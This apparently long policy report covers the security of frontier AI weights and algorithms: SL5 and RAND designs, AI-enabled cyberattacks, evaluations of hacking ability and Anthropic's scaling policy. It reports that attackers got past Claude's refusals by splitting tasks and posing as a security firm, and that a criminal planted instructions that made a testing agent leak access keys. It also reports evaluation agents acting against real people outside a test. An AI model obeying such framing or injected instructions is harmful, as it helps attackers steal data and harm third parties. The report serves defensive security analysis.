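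Government guidance for AI targets a much lower level of security. NIST (2026) is writing its own additions to SP 800-53 for AI systems, but its January outline assumes an organisation has implemented only the catalogue's moderate set of controls. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), offers what it calls basic recommendations. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for training frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value and attract capable states.

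### A sealed network for the weights

The strictest part of the design is the Weight Enclave, a separate network that holds the weights and every system that needs to read them. It sits inside a larger SL5 network, which has no connection to the outside world. The enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, so researchers cannot write a few lines there, run them and adjust, as many are used to doing. Experiments designed by an AI model run on confined machines in the larger network, where the rules are looser.

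Hardware also limits how much data can leave the enclave, and this limit should hold even if an intruder has defeated every other defence without being noticed. The Task Force leaves developers to choose a figure that suits the size of their models.

The limit works only if a model is much larger than its useful output, which might not hold for automated research. If 100,000 copies of a model work around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token, they produce 1.7 terabytes a day, nearly the size of a two-terabyte model. The Task Force suggests deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If the answers make up 1% of the text, the limit could be set at 17 gigabytes a day. A thief who used all of it would take about four months to move the full model out of the enclave, or one month for a compressed copy, and would still have to get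 it out of the larger network.

Each enclave must fit in a single building, and no cable may connect two enclaves directly. Anything over the data limit travels on encrypted disks. This complicates training one model across several sites, which have to keep exchanging updates. If the sites normally exchange updates every ten seconds, a daily courier would replace 8,640 exchanges with one. The Task Force mentions daily deliveries as a speculative possibility and says that training across sites may be infeasible.

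### Chips that do not trust the computer around them

The attack on Intel and AMD processors in the previous section also defeated NVIDIA's protection, which depends on the main processor. The Task Force's answer is an AI chip that protects itself. Under the draft, the chip handles data in this order:

1. Encrypted data arrives.
2. The chip blocks the main processor from the memory it is about to use.
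3. It decrypts the data and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the result.
5. It lets the main processor back in.

Someone who controlled the main processor would see only encrypted data. The chip must also resist physical tampering, because the weights are unencrypted during step 3.

An intruder could still extract the weights from a chip like this through a composition attack, which runs a sequence of permitted operations that are each harmless alone. The chip could refuse any sequence that the developer has not approved, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that none of them leaks the weights, alone or in combination. The second approach doesn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it makes the developer's software harder to write.

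According to the Task Force, current commercial chips do not have all the security features they need. The manufacturer has to add these features before it sends a design to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2028 has to persuade the manufacturer years earlier.

Developers would test a sample of the delivered chips. Sampling is a good way to find a feature that never worked, but it would probably miss a few chips that a spy had altered. If one chip in a thousand has been altered, testing 100 gives less than a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires testing about 3,000. The draft therefore also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, including X-rays, before first use and periodically afterwards.

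### Windowless offices and vetted staff

Everyone who uses the SL5 network must work in a room built to the US government's rules for its most closely held intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell. The room has no windows unless safety codes require them, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. If secret material is left in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

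Computers that process the weights also go into shielded racks, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Such caution is warranted partly because today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. The Task Force hasn't settled whether every rack needs the full shielding.

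The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, so repair technicians below that level would need one. Two top-level people must be present at all times, so staffing one room would take 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness.

Staff at every level fill out a private version of the US government's security clearance form. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The developer repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a company can use only records it may lawfully obtain, so it cannot check candidates against intelligence files. The Task Force calls this kind of vetting inherently limited and doubts that it is enough against the attacker in its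 threat model.

These rules are a compromise. Thiergart had argued that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that developers can't replace their many foreign technical staff, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The draft replaces clearances with private vetting and allows an office in a city such as San Francisco to join the network if it meets the same building rules as the data centre. The standards for vetting foreign staff and the question of how closely a company may monitor employees under California and Illinois law are still open.

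### Whether SL5 can be ready in time

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They would prepare the buildings, chips and staff in advance, but would not have to cut the outside connections until a model became dangerous enough.

This spares researchers years of restrictions, but it gives a state time to act before the switch. Sealing the network would not recover weights that had already been stolen, and tampered equipment or a recruited employee could move into the sealed network. The schedule is also tight. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and the SL5 Task Force considers it likely that automated research will arrive before SL5 on the default path.

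Some of the unsolved problems may remain even if developers prepare for them. The draft requires developers to hold outside data in an isolated area while software screens it for poisoned examples and hidden instructions. People then review at least a sample of what the software flags. The Task Force admits that the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker, so a developer could meet this requirement and still train on poisoned data. The Task Force is also unsure whether any long-distance link can be secure against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

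### RAND's data centre for a finished model

RAND published its design for secure inference data centres in August 2026. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, so these buildings would do no training. The design has three main elements:

- **Partitioning** divides the system into strictly separate parts, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the next.
- **Data diodes** are links that carry data in only one direction. A simple one is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An intruder can't reverse it with software because there is no return path.
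- **Formally verified protocols** are rules for passing messages between the parts. Engineers prove mathematically that the rules have the properties they should, such as never passing on a forbidden kind of message.

A question could enter through one diode and the answer could leave through another. The diodes stop an intruder from using the incoming link to send data out, but they do not check what the outgoing answers contain, so the protocols have to do that. Proofs of this kind are practical only for small, simple systems, which is one reason RAND wants minimal, purpose-built equipment. A proof also does not rule out a bribed technician or a leak that the engineers left out of their description of the system.

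RAND considers the technology proven but recommends detailed design work and prototypes first. It sees the centres as suitable for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limits on connections, software and entry will rule them out for most users.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had set out similar choices in March in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses to prevent and only later considers particular attacks. They listed the steps a data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and repeated the process. The resulting centre has custom equipment, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few staff on site. It works intermittently, so its users have to tolerate delays. It could help them plan for an emergency but might be little use during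 one.

Comer and Young also concluded that starting with general-purpose computers and adding controls "has limited upside". The SL5 standard largely takes that approach, but there are fewer alternatives for a facility that supports research, because researchers constantly change the software. A finished model can run for months on unchanged software. Their conclusion comes from a design exercise, and nobody has yet tested either kind of facility against a capable state.

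### How the two designs compare

| | SL5 standard | RAND's inference centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work protected | Training, research and internal use | Running a finished model |
| Outside connections | None, but encrypted links between the developer's own sites | Limited |
| Software | Can change, after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Ready by | 2028 or 2029 | Possible now, after design and prototyping |
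| Published cost | None | None in RAND's summary |

The closest thing to a cost estimate is the slowdown from confidential computing given in the previous section. That figure excludes the shielded buildings, escorts and couriers, as well as the time researchers lose waiting for approval to run their code, which may be the largest burden.

A developer could combine the designs by training a model in an enclave and carrying the weights on encrypted disks to an inference centre. But neither design suits a chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether developers could keep running models for users under SL5. RAND's design would allow this for a small number of users who are willing to wait. A developer that wanted both SL5 and a mass market would probably have to keep its best model inside the secure facilities and sell access to a weaker one from ordinary data centres.

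### What only a government can supply

Gekker and colleagues argue that reaching this level takes powers that only a government has, including counterintelligence support against foreign agents. They also doubt that the market will pay for SL5. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want the US government to treat the developers' security as its own responsibility. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

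The Task Force is more cautious but identifies several gaps that a company cannot easily fill alone:

- Vetting may require classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law.
- The strongest American encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors.
- The same is true of the Pentagon's programme of trusted chip factories.

RAND's claim that its centre can use existing technology does not contradict this, because even good engineering cannot reveal that a newly hired guard works for a foreign intelligence service.

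Certification is another difficulty. Under the draft, the company's own head of security or site manager approves its protected rooms, and the Task Force asks whether that provides meaningful assurance. The approver works for the company, which would lose money from any delay. RAND has outlined three alternatives: a government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, a government could authorise developers for federal work, or an industry consortium could certify its members. A consortium would be the easiest to set up without new legislation, but its members would be certifying one another.

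### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large, but it does little to protect the ideas behind a model. A 10,000-word description of a new training method is about 60 kilobytes. Even under RAND's 2024 limit for a research server, 400 kilobytes an hour, that description could be sent out in nine minutes. An employee could also remember the method. RAND's inference centre is meant to protect algorithms as well as weights, but it cannot stop researchers elsewhere from sharing what they know.

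Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this problem in RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as many chips to get the same result.

Of the 44 attack vectors in the report, six are new and specific to insights. Five involve watching or talking to people: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into conversation, and getting information from former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks information it has learned. The report also warns that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal a secret to staff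 who are not supposed to see it.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to the same OC grade as before. Each level includes the levels below it and the measures for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of key devices for intrusions |
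| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; travel rules; compulsory reporting of relationships; review of publications |
| ISL5 | Nobody in more than one top compartment; no remote work; government clearance or an equivalent; living quarters on site |

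The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice and cost little, but ISL5 would change how people work at an AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that restricting people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas. Thiergart had gone further, warning that the extreme compartments typical of government programmes would reduce the industry's productivity too much. The SL5 standard reflects some of that concern by reserving its tightest isolation for the weights, though it also protects research and software inside its sealed network.

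RAND reports that the experts disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the measures were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists have probably seen more of the attacks these measures guard against, but they are also used to employers who care less about cost.

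Whether guarding the weights is enough depends on the thief's resources. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips and engineers to build the later models that a stolen insight could improve. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one efficient model, excluding earlier research, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

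Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That would make sense against a state short of chips, but a state with plenty of them might prefer to steal the insights, and level 2 defences are designed to stop a lone professional hacker.

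## When AI does the attacker's work

RAND's grades describe an attacker by its people, time, money and existing access. RAND set them in 2024, when the amount of hacking an attacker could do still depended largely on how many people it had. AI models now do much of that work, so a small group can run operations that once needed a large one. But a state operation also depends on things other than labour, and AI affects some of them far more than others.

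### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that, over the next ten days, investigators found that a group had used the company's Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The attackers got into only a few of the organisations.

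The operators chose the targets and built a framework, which is software that gives a model tools and passes the results of one step on to the next. Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around this by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm testing a client's defences. Claude then did most of the rest:

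1. It explored the target's systems and picked out the most valuable databases.
2. It looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them.
3. It collected passwords and used them to get further in.
4. It copied out data and sorted it by intelligence value.
5. It wrote up the stolen logins and the systems it had studied, ready for the next stage.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude made mistakes, inventing some login details and presenting public information as secret.

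Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the work. If it counted actions, copying a file could count as much as choosing a target, which would understate the people's contribution. The small number of successes suggests that AI did not make the attacks especially reliable. It did reduce the human effort lost on each failed attack, since the group could try thirty organisations without thirty teams.

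The group's individual techniques were ordinary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used a standard catalogue of hacking methods to compare the group with other attackers whom Anthropic had banned. The group relied on open-source tools and used 30 techniques, and dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated medium risk used about as many. It stood out because its framework linked the techniques into one largely automatic operation, and others can copy such a framework once somebody has built it.

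### The cases in Anthropic's 2026 threat report

By the following year, others had adopted the same approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One was a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates. It built a workflow to find zero-days in network appliances, such as the devices that control remote access to a company's systems. AI agents unpacked an appliance's software, read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and wrote an exploit. They tested the exploit on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the work to the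 two students, but Anthropic describes a larger team.

The findings were only "possible" zero-days, and some may not have worked outside the laboratory. Even so, at RAND's lowest market price of $10,000 each, a dozen zero-days would cost $120,000, twelve times the whole OC2 budget. If students can find zero-days at this rate, it is much harder to argue, as some of RAND's experts did, that routine state operations have only a few, at least for network appliances.

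Another case involved a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking sites. The criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed the company's access keys for several AI services. The criminal then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in about four days, aiming to use an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed. According to Anthropic, the stolen keys came from its customers' systems, and nobody broke into its own.

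If the attack had succeeded, the criminal could have sent requests to the model but not copied its weights. The case still shows that a criminal can attack much of an industry in less than a week.

Other attackers in the report moved quickly or took a great deal of data:

- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
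- The same criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model is half that size.
- Hackers whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state group behind SolarWinds, targeted more than 20 organisations. Their AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt it until they did not.

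Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. The cases support this for attacks on ordinary companies, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it can see only what attackers do with Claude. Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 banned accounts from the year to March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had Claude help write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

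### How testers measure hacking ability

Misuse reports show what attackers have done with AI but not the most that a model can do. Testers measure that in several ways:

| Test | What the model must do | Recent result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text | GPT-5.5 passed 71% of expert-level tasks in spring 2026 | Long operations and live defenders |
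| Simulated network | Take over a network, one machine after another | GPT-6 Astra solved the UK's hardest network in every completed run | Real staff and, in earlier networks, any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Exploit development | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | Finding the flaw, reaching the target and staying hidden |
| Real products | Break into current software and devices | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges | The organisation that would be guarding the product |

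None of these tests includes bribing an employee, getting an agent hired or entering a building.

The capture-the-flag score comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose suite has 95 short tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Such tasks are becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was.

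Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, are harder because the model has to plan. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates an expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. However, the model began with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

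AISI's newest range removes some of these advantages. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI published the result in December, only eight months after it first reported a model completing The Last Ones.

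ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each step towards running arbitrary code. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra earned a perfect score.

The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, tests models on real products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only approximate. Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

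Stealth did not improve in the same way. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%. A theft that required evading detection at three separate points, with a 52% chance of success at each, would go unnoticed only 14% of the time.

The testers also describe Astra's success against strong defences differently. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems, or that can attack hardened targets from start to finish given only a general goal. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* quotes the company as giving Astra that rating. Irregular, however, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both could be right, because a product with good security features is easier to attack than one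 whose owner has used every available defence. A frontier developer should protect the main copy of its weights with every available defence, but a forgotten research copy may not be as well protected.

AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for its tests, so the public gets less help from them than the scores suggest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards. A state can avoid refusals altogether by running a downloadable model on its own machines. On AISI's short tasks, the best downloadable models were four to five months behind the closed ones, but the gap was wider on simulated networks.

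Giving a model internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but also more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access took action against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports similar incidents with Claude models.

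### How big a leap was Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, which led to a dispute over whether the company was exaggerating that ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them.

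Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks to measure how well models exploit flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help secure important software, so the increase may partly reflect a much bigger search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined.

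Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the much stronger claim at a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Associated Press). He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

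Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the tests were an internal exercise, not an outside attack. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and particular conditions. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so testers working for the government would have had access that an outsider would first have to gain.

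The official's version is therefore more credible than Warner's, and it fits Epoch AI's findings better. It is still worrying, because the model found flaws in some of the most carefully protected systems in the world. Both sides also had something to gain. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models. More than 100 security specialists, in a letter quoted by the Associated Press, called Mythos "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws while asking the government to lift restrictions on it.

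### What AI makes cheap

| What an operation needs | Effect of AI on its cost |
|---|---|
| Hackers' labour | Large reduction |
| Zero-days | Large reduction where the attacker can get a copy of the product |
| Time | Hacking is faster, but getting an agent hired is not |
| Access built up over decades | Some help online, little elsewhere |
| Legal cover | None |
| Agents on the ground | Help with choosing and approaching people, but somebody still has to go |

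The Last Ones gives a rough idea of the saving on labour. Twenty hours of an expert's time costs about $3,000 at $300,000 a year. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens in its range tests, which would cost $500 at RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand. Newer models may cost more to run, and at ten times that price the AI would cost more than the expert. Even so, an agency that may need years to recruit a thousand experts can run a thousand copies of a model at once.

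This helps states as well as amateurs. The National Security Agency's GENIE project had more access than its staff could use. AI agents could work through that kind of access, so a state that has spent decades collecting it may gain more from AI than a criminal who has none.

AI saves less labor in operations that need more than hacking. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in an OC4 operation are hackers and 40 are spies, burglars and managers. If AI does 85% of the hackers' work, nine hackers are enough, but the operation still needs 49 people.

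An AI agent could help an attacker gain access that depends on online trust. It could write the kind of useful code that won "Jia Tan" the trust of the XZ Utils project, and do so under dozens of names at once. But it cannot take a job as a night guard, swap a part in a server, or protect its operator from arrest. A criminal who uses a commercial model also leaves records with the company that runs it.

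Most of the attacks that RAND thought much more likely to succeed at OC5 than at OC4 involve people, buildings or isolated networks. AI therefore does less to narrow the gap between a routine state operation and a top-priority one than the gap between an amateur and a routine state operation, at least against systems connected to the internet.

RAND's headcounts should now be read as amounts of work rather than numbers of people. A developer that plans to stop OC3 attackers should expect some of them to be one person with a good model, and should also expect more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts will succeed. The real chance would be lower because attempts often fail for the same reason, as they did for the criminal who sought the unreleased Claude model.

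### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages, including access to their own source code, which an outsider often has to reconstruct from the finished product. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

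Finding a flaw helps a defender only if somebody fixes it. A developer can quickly update software it wrote, but it has to wait for the manufacturer to fix a network appliance, the kind of product the Changsha group was searching for flaws. False alarms also take up staff time. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

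Defenders can also use AI to detect and investigate intrusions, respond automatically and strengthen systems in advance, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The Russian group's self-rebuilding malware shows the weakness of tools that look for known malicious code, because an attacker can buy the same tools and practise against them. A developer's private monitoring is harder to practise against, and a hardware limit on outgoing data applies even when no tool recognises the malware.

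Formal verification, the mathematical proof that RAND's secure data centre relies on, could rule out whole classes of flaws instead of fixing them one by one. The labour it requires has mostly confined it to small systems. AI could reduce that labour, and engineers would not have to trust the AI's work because a separate program can check each proof. The device that limits what leaves a sealed network would be a good place to start, since it is small and its function is simple.

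In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments help. They recommend a small trial of secure facilities for running models, which would show how much the strongest protections cost.

### The December 2026 findings on encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every product that uses the same method, however well its code is written.

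The companies did not name the affected methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

Three days earlier, US agencies had given differing impressions of the threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three of them said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both can be true if the weaknesses are hard to exploit but a capable state might manage it, in which case the danger would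 be greatest for targets like model weights.

Post-quantum standards replace the methods that computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages. They do not replace the ciphers that scramble large files. The advice to adopt them therefore suggests that a stored, encrypted copy of the weights is probably safe as long as its key is, but several other defences could be at risk:

- **Links between data centres.** A state that recorded an encrypted transfer of weights could decrypt it later, and changing methods in 2027 would not protect the recording. The model would be older by then, and worth less.
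- **Attestation.** An attacker who could forge the signature on a confidential computing report would not need to tamper with a processor first.
- **Signed code.** A forged signature could let an attacker's program into the SL5 standard's sealed network.

The findings also mean that some layers that look independent could fail together. The SL5 standard's two encryption devices come from different suppliers, but if both use the same mathematics to agree on keys, one discovery could defeat both. Using a different method in each would reduce that risk. Isolated networks, guards and physical limits on outgoing data do not depend on this mathematics.

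Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. A weakness, like an algorithmic insight, may be short enough for an employee to memorise. The models that found the weaknesses are also more valuable to steal, because a state that had the weights could use them to search for more weaknesses.

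## Anthropic's policy: which attackers it promised to stop, and how that changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing its models' risks. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times. Until 2026 Anthropic promised to pause training if its security fell short. It now publishes goals and recommendations instead, and reports every few months on how well it protects its models.

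The early versions used if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model's capabilities crossed a threshold. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and the ASL-3 Security Standard set out how Anthropic would protect the weights of its more dangerous models.

### The attackers in scope in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the aim of ASL-3 security as being highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It then specifies which attackers count:

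| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| States | Programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or a recruited insider |
| Other outsiders | Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days |
| Employees | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it |

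ASL-3 covers roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's OC3 grade, but it leaves out insiders who can already reach sensitive systems, whom OC3 includes. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks, similar to RAND's figure for SL3.

The table does not clearly cover a state that targets Anthropic with simple methods, such as the password guessing that got Russian hackers into Microsoft's email. Defenses that stop criminals should also stop these methods, so the ambiguity affects what Anthropic has promised more than how secure it is.

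Anthropic left out targeted state attacks because it expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. The main danger that triggered ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's expectation is reasonable for that danger, because a state that wants such weapons already employs scientists.

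The reasoning is much weaker for hacking. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations, including finding new chains of zero-days, as an ability that needed further study, but did not tie any security level to that ability. A model could therefore become excellent at hacking, giving intelligence services an obvious reason to want it, without triggering protection against them.

Anthropic had planned to protect its models against states starting at ASL-4, a level it never worked out in detail. It said it would need at least ASL-4, and probably a higher level, once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress.

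If a model needed ASL-3 security before the company was ready, Anthropic committed to three steps:

1. It would use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If it could not do that, it would delete the weights.
3. It would pause training on any new model that became as capable as the one needing protection, until the standard was in place.

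Deleting a model could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so the commitment gave Anthropic a strong reason to finish its security work on time, and also a reason to make the standard easier to meet.

### The insider exception

The exclusion of employees with access to the weights was new in version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

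- The weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards, is more likely to cause that than a theft.
- Few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so they do not affect the level of risk significantly.
- The threat from a model that can do AI research is mostly that it sabotages the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

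The first reason holds if an insider sells the weights to one buyer who doesn't share them, but not if the insider posts them online, as somebody did with LLaMA, because anyone can then download a copy and easily remove its safeguards.

The second reason limits how often a theft might happen but not how bad it would be. Outsiders can also recruit insiders. If a criminal gang bribed a researcher who could copy the weights, the gang would be in scope but the researcher would not.

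The timing suggests that Anthropic may have relaxed the standard because the company could not meet it. This evidence is circumstantial, and the timing does not affect whether the reasons in the changelog are sound. But changing a commitment shortly before it takes effect makes a company's other commitments less credible, even if the change is sensible.

### Technicians at the cloud companies

A second dispute concerned people outside Anthropic. Version 2.2 required the company to document how its models would meet the standard even when they ran on a partner's machines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where customers can use its main models.

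Critics argued online that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy:

1. Corporate espionage teams are in scope.
2. Anthropic's weights sit in data centres run by other companies, some of which build competing models.
3. Some of those companies' staff can physically reach the machines or control the software underneath the model.
4. If such staff set out to take the weights for their employer, they would be a corporate espionage team.
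5. Anthropic's weights cannot be safer than the machines that hold them, and the critics doubted that the cloud companies could stop their own senior staff.

An Anthropic employee replied that the company seemed to them highly protected against every group in scope. They took these groups to include partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. They added that the judgement was not theirs to make and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. They also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

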